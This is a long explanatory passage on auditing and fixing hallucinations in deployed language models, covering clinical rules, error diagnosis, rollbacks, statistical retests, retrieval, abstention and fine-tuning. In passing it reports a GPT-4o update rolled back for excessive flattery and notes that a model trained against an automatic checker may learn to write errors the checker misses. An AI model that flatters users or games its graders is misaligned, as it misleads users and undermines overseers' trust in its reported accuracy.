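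The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

A tool that checks prescriptions for a pharmacist might therefore be exempt, but one that gave the same advice directly to patients would generally be a device. An exemption isn't evidence that a tool is accurate, so a hospital that buys an exempt tool has even more reason to test it. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model gave hallucinated advice on 42 of 213 prescriptions. It recommended wrong doses in 19 cases, invented drug interactions in 16 and gave false reasons for using a drug in seven.

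Invented references also defeat the purpose of explaining the advice, because a clinician can't use them to check it. Allaf and Ozcan looked up all 143 digital identifiers in the answers for which their software had verified no reference, and none existed.

England's rules for AI scribes are more direct. In April 2025, NHS England told health organisations to use only scribes registered with the UK medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements for establishing accuracy.

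### Testing, signing and retesting

A hospital should test a scribe or summary tool on its own types of notes before using it, because results from elsewhere may not apply. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, 30.2% of the items a model extracted from Korean interview notes were hallucinated, compared with 13.4% when it used English translations of the notes. The test should cover the languages, accents and types of appointment the hospital handles, and hospital staff should run the software themselves.

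Once the tool is in use, a clinician should read and sign every note. Checking only a sample can estimate the error rate, but it leaves errors in the other notes uncorrected. Signing soon after the appointment matters most for omissions, because the clinician has to remember what the note left out. Ontario's guidelines instructed doctors to review each note, but AI scribes did not have to make them confirm that they had. A confirmation button would record who approved the note, though people can click it without reading.

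Regular audits should compare a random sample of recordings with both the draft and the signed notes. Suppose a hospital samples 200 notes and finds major errors in 20 drafts, and clinicians correct 12 of them (60%) before signing. If the next audit also finds major errors in 20 drafts but 14 are still wrong after signing, the clinicians may have stopped reading carefully, even though the tool is no worse. The hospital has to keep the sampled recordings, with patients' consent, until the audit is finished so that auditors can check what was said.

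The hospital should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or anyone changes the instructions, including note templates. One new template in the Tortus study increased major hallucinations. A retest should also list new errors separately, even when the total falls. In the prescription study, the number of prescriptions with hallucinated advice fell from 42 to 10 when the model received reference information about the drugs, but one of those 10 had been free of hallucinations before the change.

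## Choosing a remedy, rolling back and checking that it worked

After a failed audit, a company has to contain the harm within hours and then repair the fault, which can take weeks. The immediate action depends mostly on how far the error rate is over the limit, and the repair depends on why the answers were wrong.

### Sorting the errors by cause

Suppose an audit of the invented document assistant finds hallucinations in 32 of 400 answers, or 8%. The team has stored each question with the passages the search software fetched, so it can check every error in this order:

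1. Is the verified answer right? If the answer key used an expired contract, the assistant may have been correct.
2. Does the question assume something false? An employee may ask when the penalty in clause 9 applies, although clause 9 contains no penalty.
3. Did the fetched passages contain the answer? If another document did, the search failed.
4. If no document contained it, the model lacked the fact and should have declined.
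5. If the passages did contain it, the model misread them.

In the invented audit, the search failed in 15 cases, and the model misread the passage in eight, lacked the fact in four and accepted a false premise in two. The other three apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. Removing them lowers the rate to 29 in 400, or 7.25%, assuming that a recheck of answers marked right finds no missed errors. The interval of 5.1% to 10.2% is still above the 5% limit for withdrawal. Even a perfect search repair would leave 14 errors, or 3.5%, so the team also has to improve how the model reads the passages.

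*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule that automates part of this sorting using faithfulness and context recall, which is roughly the share of the needed facts that the fetched passages contain. The rule attributes an error to the search if recall is low, and to the model if recall is adequate but faithfulness is low. If both are adequate, a person checks the reference answer and the judge. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers whose causes were known, the rule assigned 306 to the search and 260 to the model, left 34 undecided, and matched the true cause in 91% of cases. In real use, a judge model has to estimate both scores and will make some mistakes. Auditors also usually measure recall against the verified answer, so the invented team checks the answer key first, because an error there can look like a search failure.

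The team can get stronger evidence by giving the model the right passage and asking the question again several times, since answers vary. If the model now answers correctly, the problem was the search. If it still gets the answer wrong, a better search won't be enough. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) also reran questions, with strict, looser or no reliance on fetched documents, and found that answers were often unfaithful even when the search results were good.

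"Not found" can have several causes. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides the process into cutting documents into pieces, searching the pieces, ranking the results again and writing the answer. The software may have cut a clause in half, missed it in the search or dropped it in the second ranking, and each fault needs a different repair.

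Diagnosis is much harder when a system searches several times before it answers. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault at a known step, let the system continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could find that step. A method based on how well the fetched documents covered the question located 91% of faults at the first step but none at the second or third. It picked the first step in 96% of all failures. An AI judge and a method based on repairing single steps found only 25% to 48% of the later faults. For such systems, an automatic diagnosis can suggest where to look, but an engineer needs to check it.

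### Matching the action to the cause

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), of the Canadian bank CIBC, argue for matching remedies to the causes of errors. For example, they say that when a model's information is merely out of date, fetching current documents would be more efficient than retraining the model. They treat an identified cause as only probable, since one error can have several causes. Their case study reports no error rates, so it doesn't show how much the matching helps.

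The invented company combines the cause with the bands it derived from its costs.

| Cause | First action at 2% to 5% | First action above 5%, or after one severe error | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document not found | Reviewers search the collection themselves | Block the affected topic | Repair the search or add the document |
| Document found but misread | Reviewers compare each answer with the passage | Roll back to the last version that passed | Change the instructions, the model or its training |
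| Model lacked the fact | Reviewers reject answers that no passage supports | Block questions the files don't cover | Supply the fact, or get the model to decline |
| False premise accepted | Reviewers check what the question assumes | Send questions on that topic to the legal department | Instructions or training examples that correct the premise |
| Verified answer wrong | Correct the key and regrade | The same, with restrictions until the new result | Two independent checks of each entry |

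If the error rate is below 2%, the company records the errors and puts the lasting fix in its next release. If the rate is above 5% and the errors are spread over many topics and causes, the company withdraws the whole assistant, because blocking one topic won't bring the rate down far enough.

### Adding review and blocking topics

Review is the mildest of the quick actions, but it requires more staff. If checking an answer takes three minutes, reviewing all 20,000 answers takes 1,000 hours a month, the work of more than six full-time employees. Reviewing only the 4,000 contract answers takes 200 hours. A company that can't find that many reviewers quickly could start with contracts and suspend the other topics that need review.

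Blocking a topic needs no reviewers, but the filter has to recognise the topic. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the 4,000 contract questions asked each month. The remaining 200 get through, and at a 10% error rate about 20 wrong answers reach employees, compared with 400 before. If the filter also stops 3% of the 16,000 questions on other topics, it refuses 480 questions by mistake.

A block on specific queries can miss rewordings of the same question, as happened when Google removed some health summaries in January 2026. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that The Guardian had found misleading health information in AI Overviews, including normal ranges for liver tests that didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google then removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a version with "liver function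 tests". On 12 January, Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still brought up a summary. Before relying on a block, a team should test it with several rewordings of every question it is meant to stop.

The evidence behind the removal was examples and expert opinions, and neither report mentions a measured error rate. Google replied that its clinicians had found much of the information accurate. Both sides could be right, because a range can be correct but leave out the patient's age. That omission could still lead a patient with liver disease to put off seeing a doctor.

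### Withdrawing a feature

Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, also because of individual errors. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, readers received a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The alerts looked as if they came from the news organisations' own apps. The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised an update that would make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this did not go far enough. After another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* content, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps.

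A label warns readers to be careful, but it doesn't lower the error rate or show which alerts are false. Few people will open an article to check a headline that seems clear. Reporters Without Borders demanded that the feature stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No audit could establish that, since even 300,000 alerts without an error would not rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000. A company that withdraws a feature should set a condition for its return that testing can verify.

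New York City took much longer to withdraw a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, and the local newsroom THE CITY showed that it gave illegal advice, such as telling employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. Fortune (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city then added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. It was gone by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first report. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and presented its removal as a way to save money. Neither account mentions an error rate that would have required the city to act.

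A company can also withdraw a model from some users but not others. In late 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, along with links to fake news articles, according to Fortune (2025). Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio website, but Android Authority reported that developers could still use it in their own software. Blackburn rejected Google's position that the removal sufficiently reduced the risk (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She had a point, because the model was unchanged and any product built on it could repeat the allegation.

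### Rolling back

A rollback replaces the current system with an earlier version that passed its audit. For example, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, although the fault was excessive flattery rather than hallucination. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

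OpenAI also said that it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress rather than to block releases directly. After the rollback, it committed to treating hallucination as a reason to block a launch.

The invented company can roll back only if it has kept everything that made up the earlier version:

- the fixed version of the model
- the instructions
- the search settings and filters
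- the document index, which is the searchable copy of the collection

Restoring the old model but keeping the new instructions creates a combination that nobody has audited. Restoring an old copy of the index brings back expired contracts and leaves out new ones, so it is usually better to rebuild the index from current documents with the old settings, then check a small sample before reopening the assistant.

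The company should name one person on each shift who can order a rollback without calling a meeting. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 6%, each day of delay results in about 26 extra bad answers, so waiting four days for a committee would result in about 105. The manager responsible for the product's success shouldn't be able to veto the order. Returning to the new version can wait for the audit team's approval, because delay does less harm once the old version is back.

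A rollback isn't always possible or safe. The supplier of a hosted model may have retired the old version, and the company can't restore it because it never had a copy. The old version may also have a security flaw that the update fixed, such as one that let employees see other people's personnel files. In either case, the company has to block the topic or withdraw the assistant.

Rolling back to the old version doesn't always help. If the errors began when someone loaded 500 badly scanned contracts, the old version will misread the same scans. The team can check whether it does better by running both versions on a random sample of recent questions.

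### Testing the repair on the same 500 prompts

In the invented example, engineers repair the search and rewrite the instructions. The audit team then draws 500 prompts at random from a part of the log that the engineers haven't seen. It runs the old and repaired versions on all 500 with the same documents, and reviewers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. In this table, "sound" includes refusals.

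| Invented counts | Repaired: sound | Repaired: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: sound | 452 | 8 | 460 |
| Old: hallucinated | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 478 | 22 | 500 |

Errors fall from 40 to 22, with 26 fixed and 8 new. The other 466 prompts had the same result both times, so they give no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the prompts whose result changed:

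(fixed − new)² ÷ (fixed + new) = (26 − 8)² ÷ 34 ≈ 9.5

If the repair made no difference, each of the 34 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a value of 9.5 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.002). The exact form of the test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 on the same assumption, which is about 0.3%. It is safer when few results change. Pothuru and colleagues used the exact test to compare two of their diagnostic methods on 51 failures. One found the faulty step in 59% of cases and the other in 49%, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.33).

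Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because neither can get an easier set. If the 40 and 22 errors had come from two separate samples of 500, *p* would be about 0.02.

The test shows that the repaired version is better, but not that its error rate is below the 5% limit. It made errors on 4.4% of the 500 prompts, with an interval of 2.9% to 6.6%. If the true rate is 4.4%, the team would need to grade about 5,000 answers to show that it is below 5%. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,250 hours, so another repair would probably take less work.

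The team should also read the eight new errors, because a single severe one costs $13,000. If the 26 fixed errors were all minor, at $20 each, they would have cost $520 in total.

Repeated questions can make the result look more general than it is. Suppose 15 of the 26 fixes come from the same question about parental leave, which the engineers solved by correcting one document. The improvement is real for that month's questions. But if the team counts those 15 as one fix, it has 12 fixes against eight new errors, and McNemar's value falls to 0.8 (*p* ≈ 0.37). That is little evidence that the repair will help with next month's questions.

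### Why the test needs fresh prompts

The team can't use the 29 errors from the failed audit to measure the repair, because the engineers used them to build it. If an engineer stored the right answers to all 29 questions, the assistant would score perfectly on them without improving on anything else. Less extreme repairs, such as adjusting the instructions until those answers come out right, have the same problem.

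Retesting only the questions the assistant got wrong would overstate the improvement even if the engineers had never seen them. Suppose the assistant gets each of 80 difficult questions wrong half the time, so one run produces about 40 errors. If the team reruns only those 40 questions without changing the assistant, about 20 answers will now be right, and the errors will seem to have halved.

The 29 old errors belong on the team's separate list of past failures. Once engineers have studied the remaining 22 errors, the 500 prompts are no longer a fresh test, so the next repair should be checked on a new sample.

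### Comparing coverage as well

A repair can also reduce errors by making the assistant decline more often. Both of the hypothetical repairs below fix 26 errors and add 8, so McNemar's test statistic is 9.5 for each.

| Invented version | Answered, out of 500 | Wrong | Right | Wrong share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 450 | 40 | 410 | 8.9% |
| Repair A | 445 | 22 | 423 | 4.9% |
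| Repair B | 250 | 22 | 228 | 8.8% |

Repair A gives employees more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Repair B removes 18 wrong answers but also 182 right ones. If the company set a minimum coverage of 85% before the test, Repair B fails regardless of its error count.

New York City's chatbot had a similar problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says that the agency responsible claimed over 95% accuracy and "nearly zero hallucinations". The auditors found that the agency had calculated accuracy as a share of prompts recorded. As a share of questions asked, it was 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The agency had also reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. Those 48 weren't a random sample, so they can't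 be used to calculate a coverage rate, but they show why a low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a chatbot useful.

### Returning to full use

Once a version meets both limits, the invented company can give it to one department first, with reviewers checking the answers, and keep the old version ready. After a month, the team audits a new random sample from the log, because employees may have changed what they ask while the assistant was restricted. If the version passes again, the company opens the assistant to everyone and resets the weekly control chart to the new error rate, since the old alarm level would be slow to show that the repair had stopped working.

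## Retrieval, abstention and fine-tuning

The invented assistant's errors came from failed searches, misread passages, missing facts and false premises. Retrieval augmentation gives a model the facts it lacks, abstention makes it decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A company can combine these remedies, but each can add new errors.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

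Retrieval augmentation means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it answers from them. The invented assistant already works this way. Its software cuts every document into passages beforehand and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an employee asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and collects the 50 passages with the closest numbers. A slower program then compares those passages with the question and selects the best five. The language model writes the answer using the question and these five passages.

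The search can return the wrong text because contracts with two suppliers may be almost identical apart from the names. The selection step may keep the general rule on repairs and drop the passage with the exception for safety equipment. Keeping 20 passages instead of five makes that omission less likely, but gives the model more irrelevant text that it could mistake for the answer. When writing its answer, the model may combine terms from two contracts, leave out a condition, or rely on something it learned in training instead of the passage.

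These losses compound. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions, the selection step keeps it 95% of the time, and the model then reads it correctly 97% of the time. The assistant gives a properly supported answer to 87.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97). A model that reads 99% of passages correctly would raise this only to 89.3%, while a search that finds the right passage for 99% of questions would raise it to 91.2%. The remaining questions need not all produce hallucinations, because the model can decline to answer if the passages don't contain the answer.

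Retrieval also brings in any faults in the sources, as when chatbots repeated web pages about an invented eye disease. It doesn't stop a model from misreading good sources either, which is one reason the legal research tools in the Stanford test still hallucinated.

### HalluHard, with and without web search

*HalluHard* (2026) measures how much web search helps on difficult, open-ended questions. The benchmark has 950 questions about court cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. Each one opens a conversation with two follow-up questions, and the model has to cite sources for the factual claims in all three answers.

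For each of the three subjects other than programming, the researchers used 100 conversations and drew five claims at random from every answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. A judge built on GPT-5 mini searched the web for each cited source, opened the full text where it could, and decided whether the text supported the claim. Programming answers needed a different method because a web search can't find a function that the model defined earlier in the same answer. For these, the judge read all 600 answers in full and marked each one as hallucinated if it contained a false installation step, import or function call.

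The researchers tested two models both with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Hallucination rate | Court cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
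| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most on research and medical guidelines, where it cut Claude's rate by almost two thirds. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on court cases or to Claude on programming, where the small increases could easily be due to chance. The average needs careful interpretation because it combines shares of claims in three subjects with a share of whole answers in the fourth. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, so 30% is a poor estimate of how often these models were wrong in daily use.

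More reasoning reduced hallucinations less reliably than search did. On court cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at 45% to 46% at all three of its settings. The researchers note that models tend to write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

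In the subjects that required citations, the rate also rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model receives the whole conversation each time and builds on its earlier mistakes. An audit that samples only the first answer in each conversation could miss many errors. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

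### Why a real citation may not support its claim

Search is much better at preventing bad references than at making the model report its sources correctly. For research questions, *HalluHard* separates faulty references from claims that the cited source does not support.

| Research questions | Bad reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
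| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

When GPT-5.2 used search, the judge found that 52.6% of its claims were hallucinated. An auditor who checked only the references would have reported a rate of 6.4%.

The researchers suggest that this happens because paper titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models also could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that cannot read the full text can still find a paper that looks relevant, fill in the findings from memory or a short extract, and attach a working link.

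The kind of source probably also explains part of the gap between 29.5% and 51.6%. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages much more often than GPT did, while GPT more often fetched research papers. A reader who needs the original study might still prefer the papers. The invented assistant would make a similar error if it linked a statement about repairs to clause 9 of the right contract, when clause 9 covers late delivery.

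### What a separate checking step adds

A company can run a check like HalluHard's before the user sees the answer. A second model opens the cited passage, compares it with the claim and blocks the answer if the passage does not support it. In HalluHard, the web searches for judging ten answers cost about $0.11, not including the judge model's fees.

The invented judge from earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the assistant writes 10,000 answers and 800 contain a hallucination, the judge blocks 640 of those and lets 160 through. It also blocks 460 of the 9,200 sound answers. Employees receive the remaining 8,900 answers, of which 1.8% contain a hallucination, compared with 8% without the judge. However, coverage falls to 89%, and employees have to wait for the second model.

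Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, add repetition. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent attempts are all wrong is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

When *p* is 0.6, five attempts are all wrong about 1% of the time. But picking one of the five at random is no better than asking once, so the system needs a judge to find a right answer. If the judge is unreliable, it can vote several times on each answer and the majority decides. A judge that wrongly accepts a quarter of bad answers in a single vote would accept only 1.2% of them by a majority of 17 votes.

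That calculation requires the votes to be independent, but a real judge that misunderstands a clause may misunderstand it all 17 times. The experiments could not test this, because Rautenberg and Schippkus simulated the judge by reversing a quarter of the correct verdicts at random. They used a small model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which had to pick out a specific word in three short tasks. The results matched the formulas, as they should when the errors are random. Repetition also helps little on a question that the model almost always gets wrong, because *p* is then close to zero.

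### Answering only above a cut-off

Unlike a checking step, abstention can work without evidence to check against, if the system can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. It can use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, ask the model how confident it is as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. It then answers only if this confidence is above a cut-off. The estimates don't have to be accurate, but right answers have to score higher than wrong ones most of the time.

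Suppose the invented team grades 1,000 answers, each with a confidence score. The last two columns use the earlier figures, in which an answer saves $8 and an error costs $400 without review or $160 with it. These columns exclude the cost of review.

| Cut-off (invented) | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of attempted answers | Value without review | Value with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
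| None | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | −$32,000 | −$8,000 |
| 50% | 900 | 855 | 45 | 5% | −$10,800 | $0 |
| 70% | 750 | 735 | 15 | 2% | $0 | $3,600 |
| 90% | 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% | $2,000 | $3,200 |

Each increase in the cut-off withholds more right answers for every error it prevents. Raising it from nothing to 50% removes 55 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Raising it from 70% to 90% removes ten wrong answers and 240 right ones. Without review, that last increase is worth making, because the ten errors would cost $4,000 and the 250 withheld answers would have saved $2,000. With review, the ten errors would cost only $1,600, so the company does better at 70%. The trade-off is the same as in penalised scoring, but measured in dollars instead of points.

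Neither cut-off would meet a minimum coverage of 85%. If management insists on that minimum, it has to accept a 5% error rate for now or find a confidence measure that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

In a separate experiment, *HalluHard* put 350 short questions to models, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was obscure. The researchers attribute the guessing to traces that obscure items leave in the training text, which are enough to prompt an answer. An auditor who tests abstention only with invented diseases or products could therefore overestimate how often a model will decline when it should.

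### Conformal methods

The table shows five errors in 500 answers at the 90% cut-off, but that is compatible with a true error rate of 0.4% to 2.3%. Conformal methods choose the cut-off by a rule with a guarantee. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, of Stanford, applied them to the factual claims in language models' answers. Their system removes doubtful claims and keeps the rest of the answer.

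Suppose the team wants at most 10% of answers to contain a false claim after this filtering. It collects 99 answers, called calibration examples, and proceeds as follows:

1. The system gives every claim in the 99 answers a confidence score, and people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Each answer gets a score equal to the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or zero if all its claims are true.
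3. The team sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
4. In every new answer, the system deletes all claims with a confidence at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85 and a new answer contains a true claim at 0.95, a false one at 0.80 and a true one at 0.70, only the first stays in the answer. The answer now contains no errors, but it has also lost a true claim.

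With *n* calibration examples and an error target of *α*, the position of the cut-off in the sorted list is

(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

which is 100 × 0.9 = 90 here. The reason is a matter of ranks. A new answer also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the answer is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the lowest 90 is 90%, and in that case its most convincing false claim is at or below the cut-off, so the system deletes all its false claims.

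Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee correctness for 80% to 90% of answers on tests such as biographies and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original text. Their method works with any model and needs few human labels.

The guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so the assistant could have errors in 5% of its answers about policies and manuals and 30% of those about contracts and still average 10%. It is also an average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 examples, the true error rate for one particular set could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, and the team won't know what it is.

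An answer that loses all its claims counts as a success too, because it contains nothing false. If the filter removes every claim from 60% of answers and 10% of all answers still contain an error, a quarter of the answers left for employees to read contain an error. The team should report coverage and the error rate among non-empty answers alongside the guarantee.

### When the data shift

The rank argument fails if new answers differ from the calibration examples. If a new model version gives false claims a confidence of 0.90 where the old one gave them 0.70, a cut-off of 0.85 no longer removes them.

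*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested such a mismatch. The researchers set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4's answers and applied it to answers from small open models. The share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods that checked claims against the documents were more reliable, but only because they discarded much more of the answers. They lost this advantage with other models.

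A company can cause a shift without changing the model or the questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (October 2026) varied quantization and temperature on eight small models and four datasets. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run, and temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and for new answers substantially overstated how reliable the method would be after the settings changed.

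Both studies used small models, so the size of the loss may differ for the large hosted models that most companies rent. But the weakness is mathematical and applies to any model. The team should therefore recalibrate the cut-off whenever a change triggers a new audit, and compare the promised rate with a fresh random sample each month.

### Training on factual answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples or rewards. To make a model more factual, developers can have it write several answers to each question, check the claims, and pair a more accurate answer with a less accurate one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make the more accurate answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

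Katherine Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Meta's chat version in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. An automatic checker can supply the pairs cheaply, but the model may learn to write errors that the checker misses. It may also learn to write less, so developers have to compare the number of correct claims as well as the error rate.

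Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked it short factual questions, repeating each one many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned versions of the model on these kinds of questions, varying the share of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown ones, it gave more wrong answers about other facts, roughly in proportion to how many it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. One explanation is that a model trained to state things it has no basis for learns to do so in general. The experiment used a single model that is now several generations old, so its numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The result is still a good reason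 for the invented company to put a new leave rule in the document collection instead of training the model on it.

### Rewarding honest abstention

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. TruthRL (Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which scores the answers a model writes and makes the model more likely to write the kind that scored well. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

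The training scores several answers to the same question and compares each score with the average. Suppose a model answers four times and is right once, wrong twice and declines once. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, the average is 0.25. Declining and wrong answers both score below it, so the training discourages them equally. TruthRL scores a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, which lowers the average to −0.25. Declining is now above the average, so the training makes it more likely. If the model had been right three times and declined once, the average would be 0.75 and the training would discourage declining.

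Wei and colleagues reported that TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. It also improved a combined score that credits right answers and penalises wrong ones by 21.1%. The gains appeared in both Qwen and Llama models, with and without retrieved documents. The main experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and questions with short answers, which are easier to score than long answers with many claims.

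### Post-training and confident errors

Ordinary post-training, which aims mainly at helpful answers, can make errors harder to detect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models before and after post-training on 22,267 trivia questions in *The Alignment Paradox*. They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this average was at least 95%.

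| Model, with parameters in billions | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Wrong share of confident answers before | Wrong share of confident answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo (12) | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

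The number of confident errors rose 10 to 35 times. The share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the published counts and shown in the last two columns, rose only 3 to 10 times, because the post-trained models also gave more right answers with high confidence. Even so, if a company had set its confidence cut-off at 95%, about 4% of the answers above it would have been wrong with the original Mistral model and 25% with the post-trained one.

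Asking again often failed to expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question behind a confident error, 68.4% of the errors kept coming back unchanged. They also tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one in 78% of pairs before post-training but only 51% afterwards, close to the 50% expected by chance. Five quick defences, including cautious instructions and asking the model to correct itself, removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors when required to preserve at least 97% of the right answers.

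Part of the increase comes from the chat format, in which markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the original models and still found 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as before post-training. They conclude that changes inside the model account for most of the effect, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. With plain prompts, only 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3 and 15% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The distinction matters little for an audit, since people use these models in the chat format.

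The researchers trace part of the problem to DPO, which keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, however wide the gap already is, even when the model has no good basis for the preferred one. Their version caps the gap according to how uncertain the model is. In a long training run with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this cut confident errors by up to 35.3% (850 errors) compared with standard DPO. Roughly 1,560 remained, about 16 times as many as the model made before any post-training.

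All of these results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and from trivia questions with short answers, which software graded by matching words. The leading hosted models are much larger and may behave differently. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had also made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, so the effect is not limited to small models. TruthRL's results are compatible with this, because TruthRL rewards declining to answer and ordinary post-training mostly does not. A team that uses a confidence cut-off should test it on the post-trained version that employees will use.

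### Comparing the three remedies

| | Retrieval | Confidence cut-off | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Days or weeks | Hours or days, if the team has graded answers with scores | Weeks |
| Main cost | A search and a longer input for every answer | Right answers that users no longer get | Training examples, computing time and a full audit |
| Causes it addresses | Missing or outdated facts | Errors that come with low confidence, whatever the cause | Guessing, misreading and false premises |
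| Side effects | Real citations that do not support the claim | Lower coverage, and false security if data shift | New errors on other topics and possible overconfidence |
| Main evidence | Large models on deliberately hard questions | Small models, mostly with mismatched data | Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mostly short questions |

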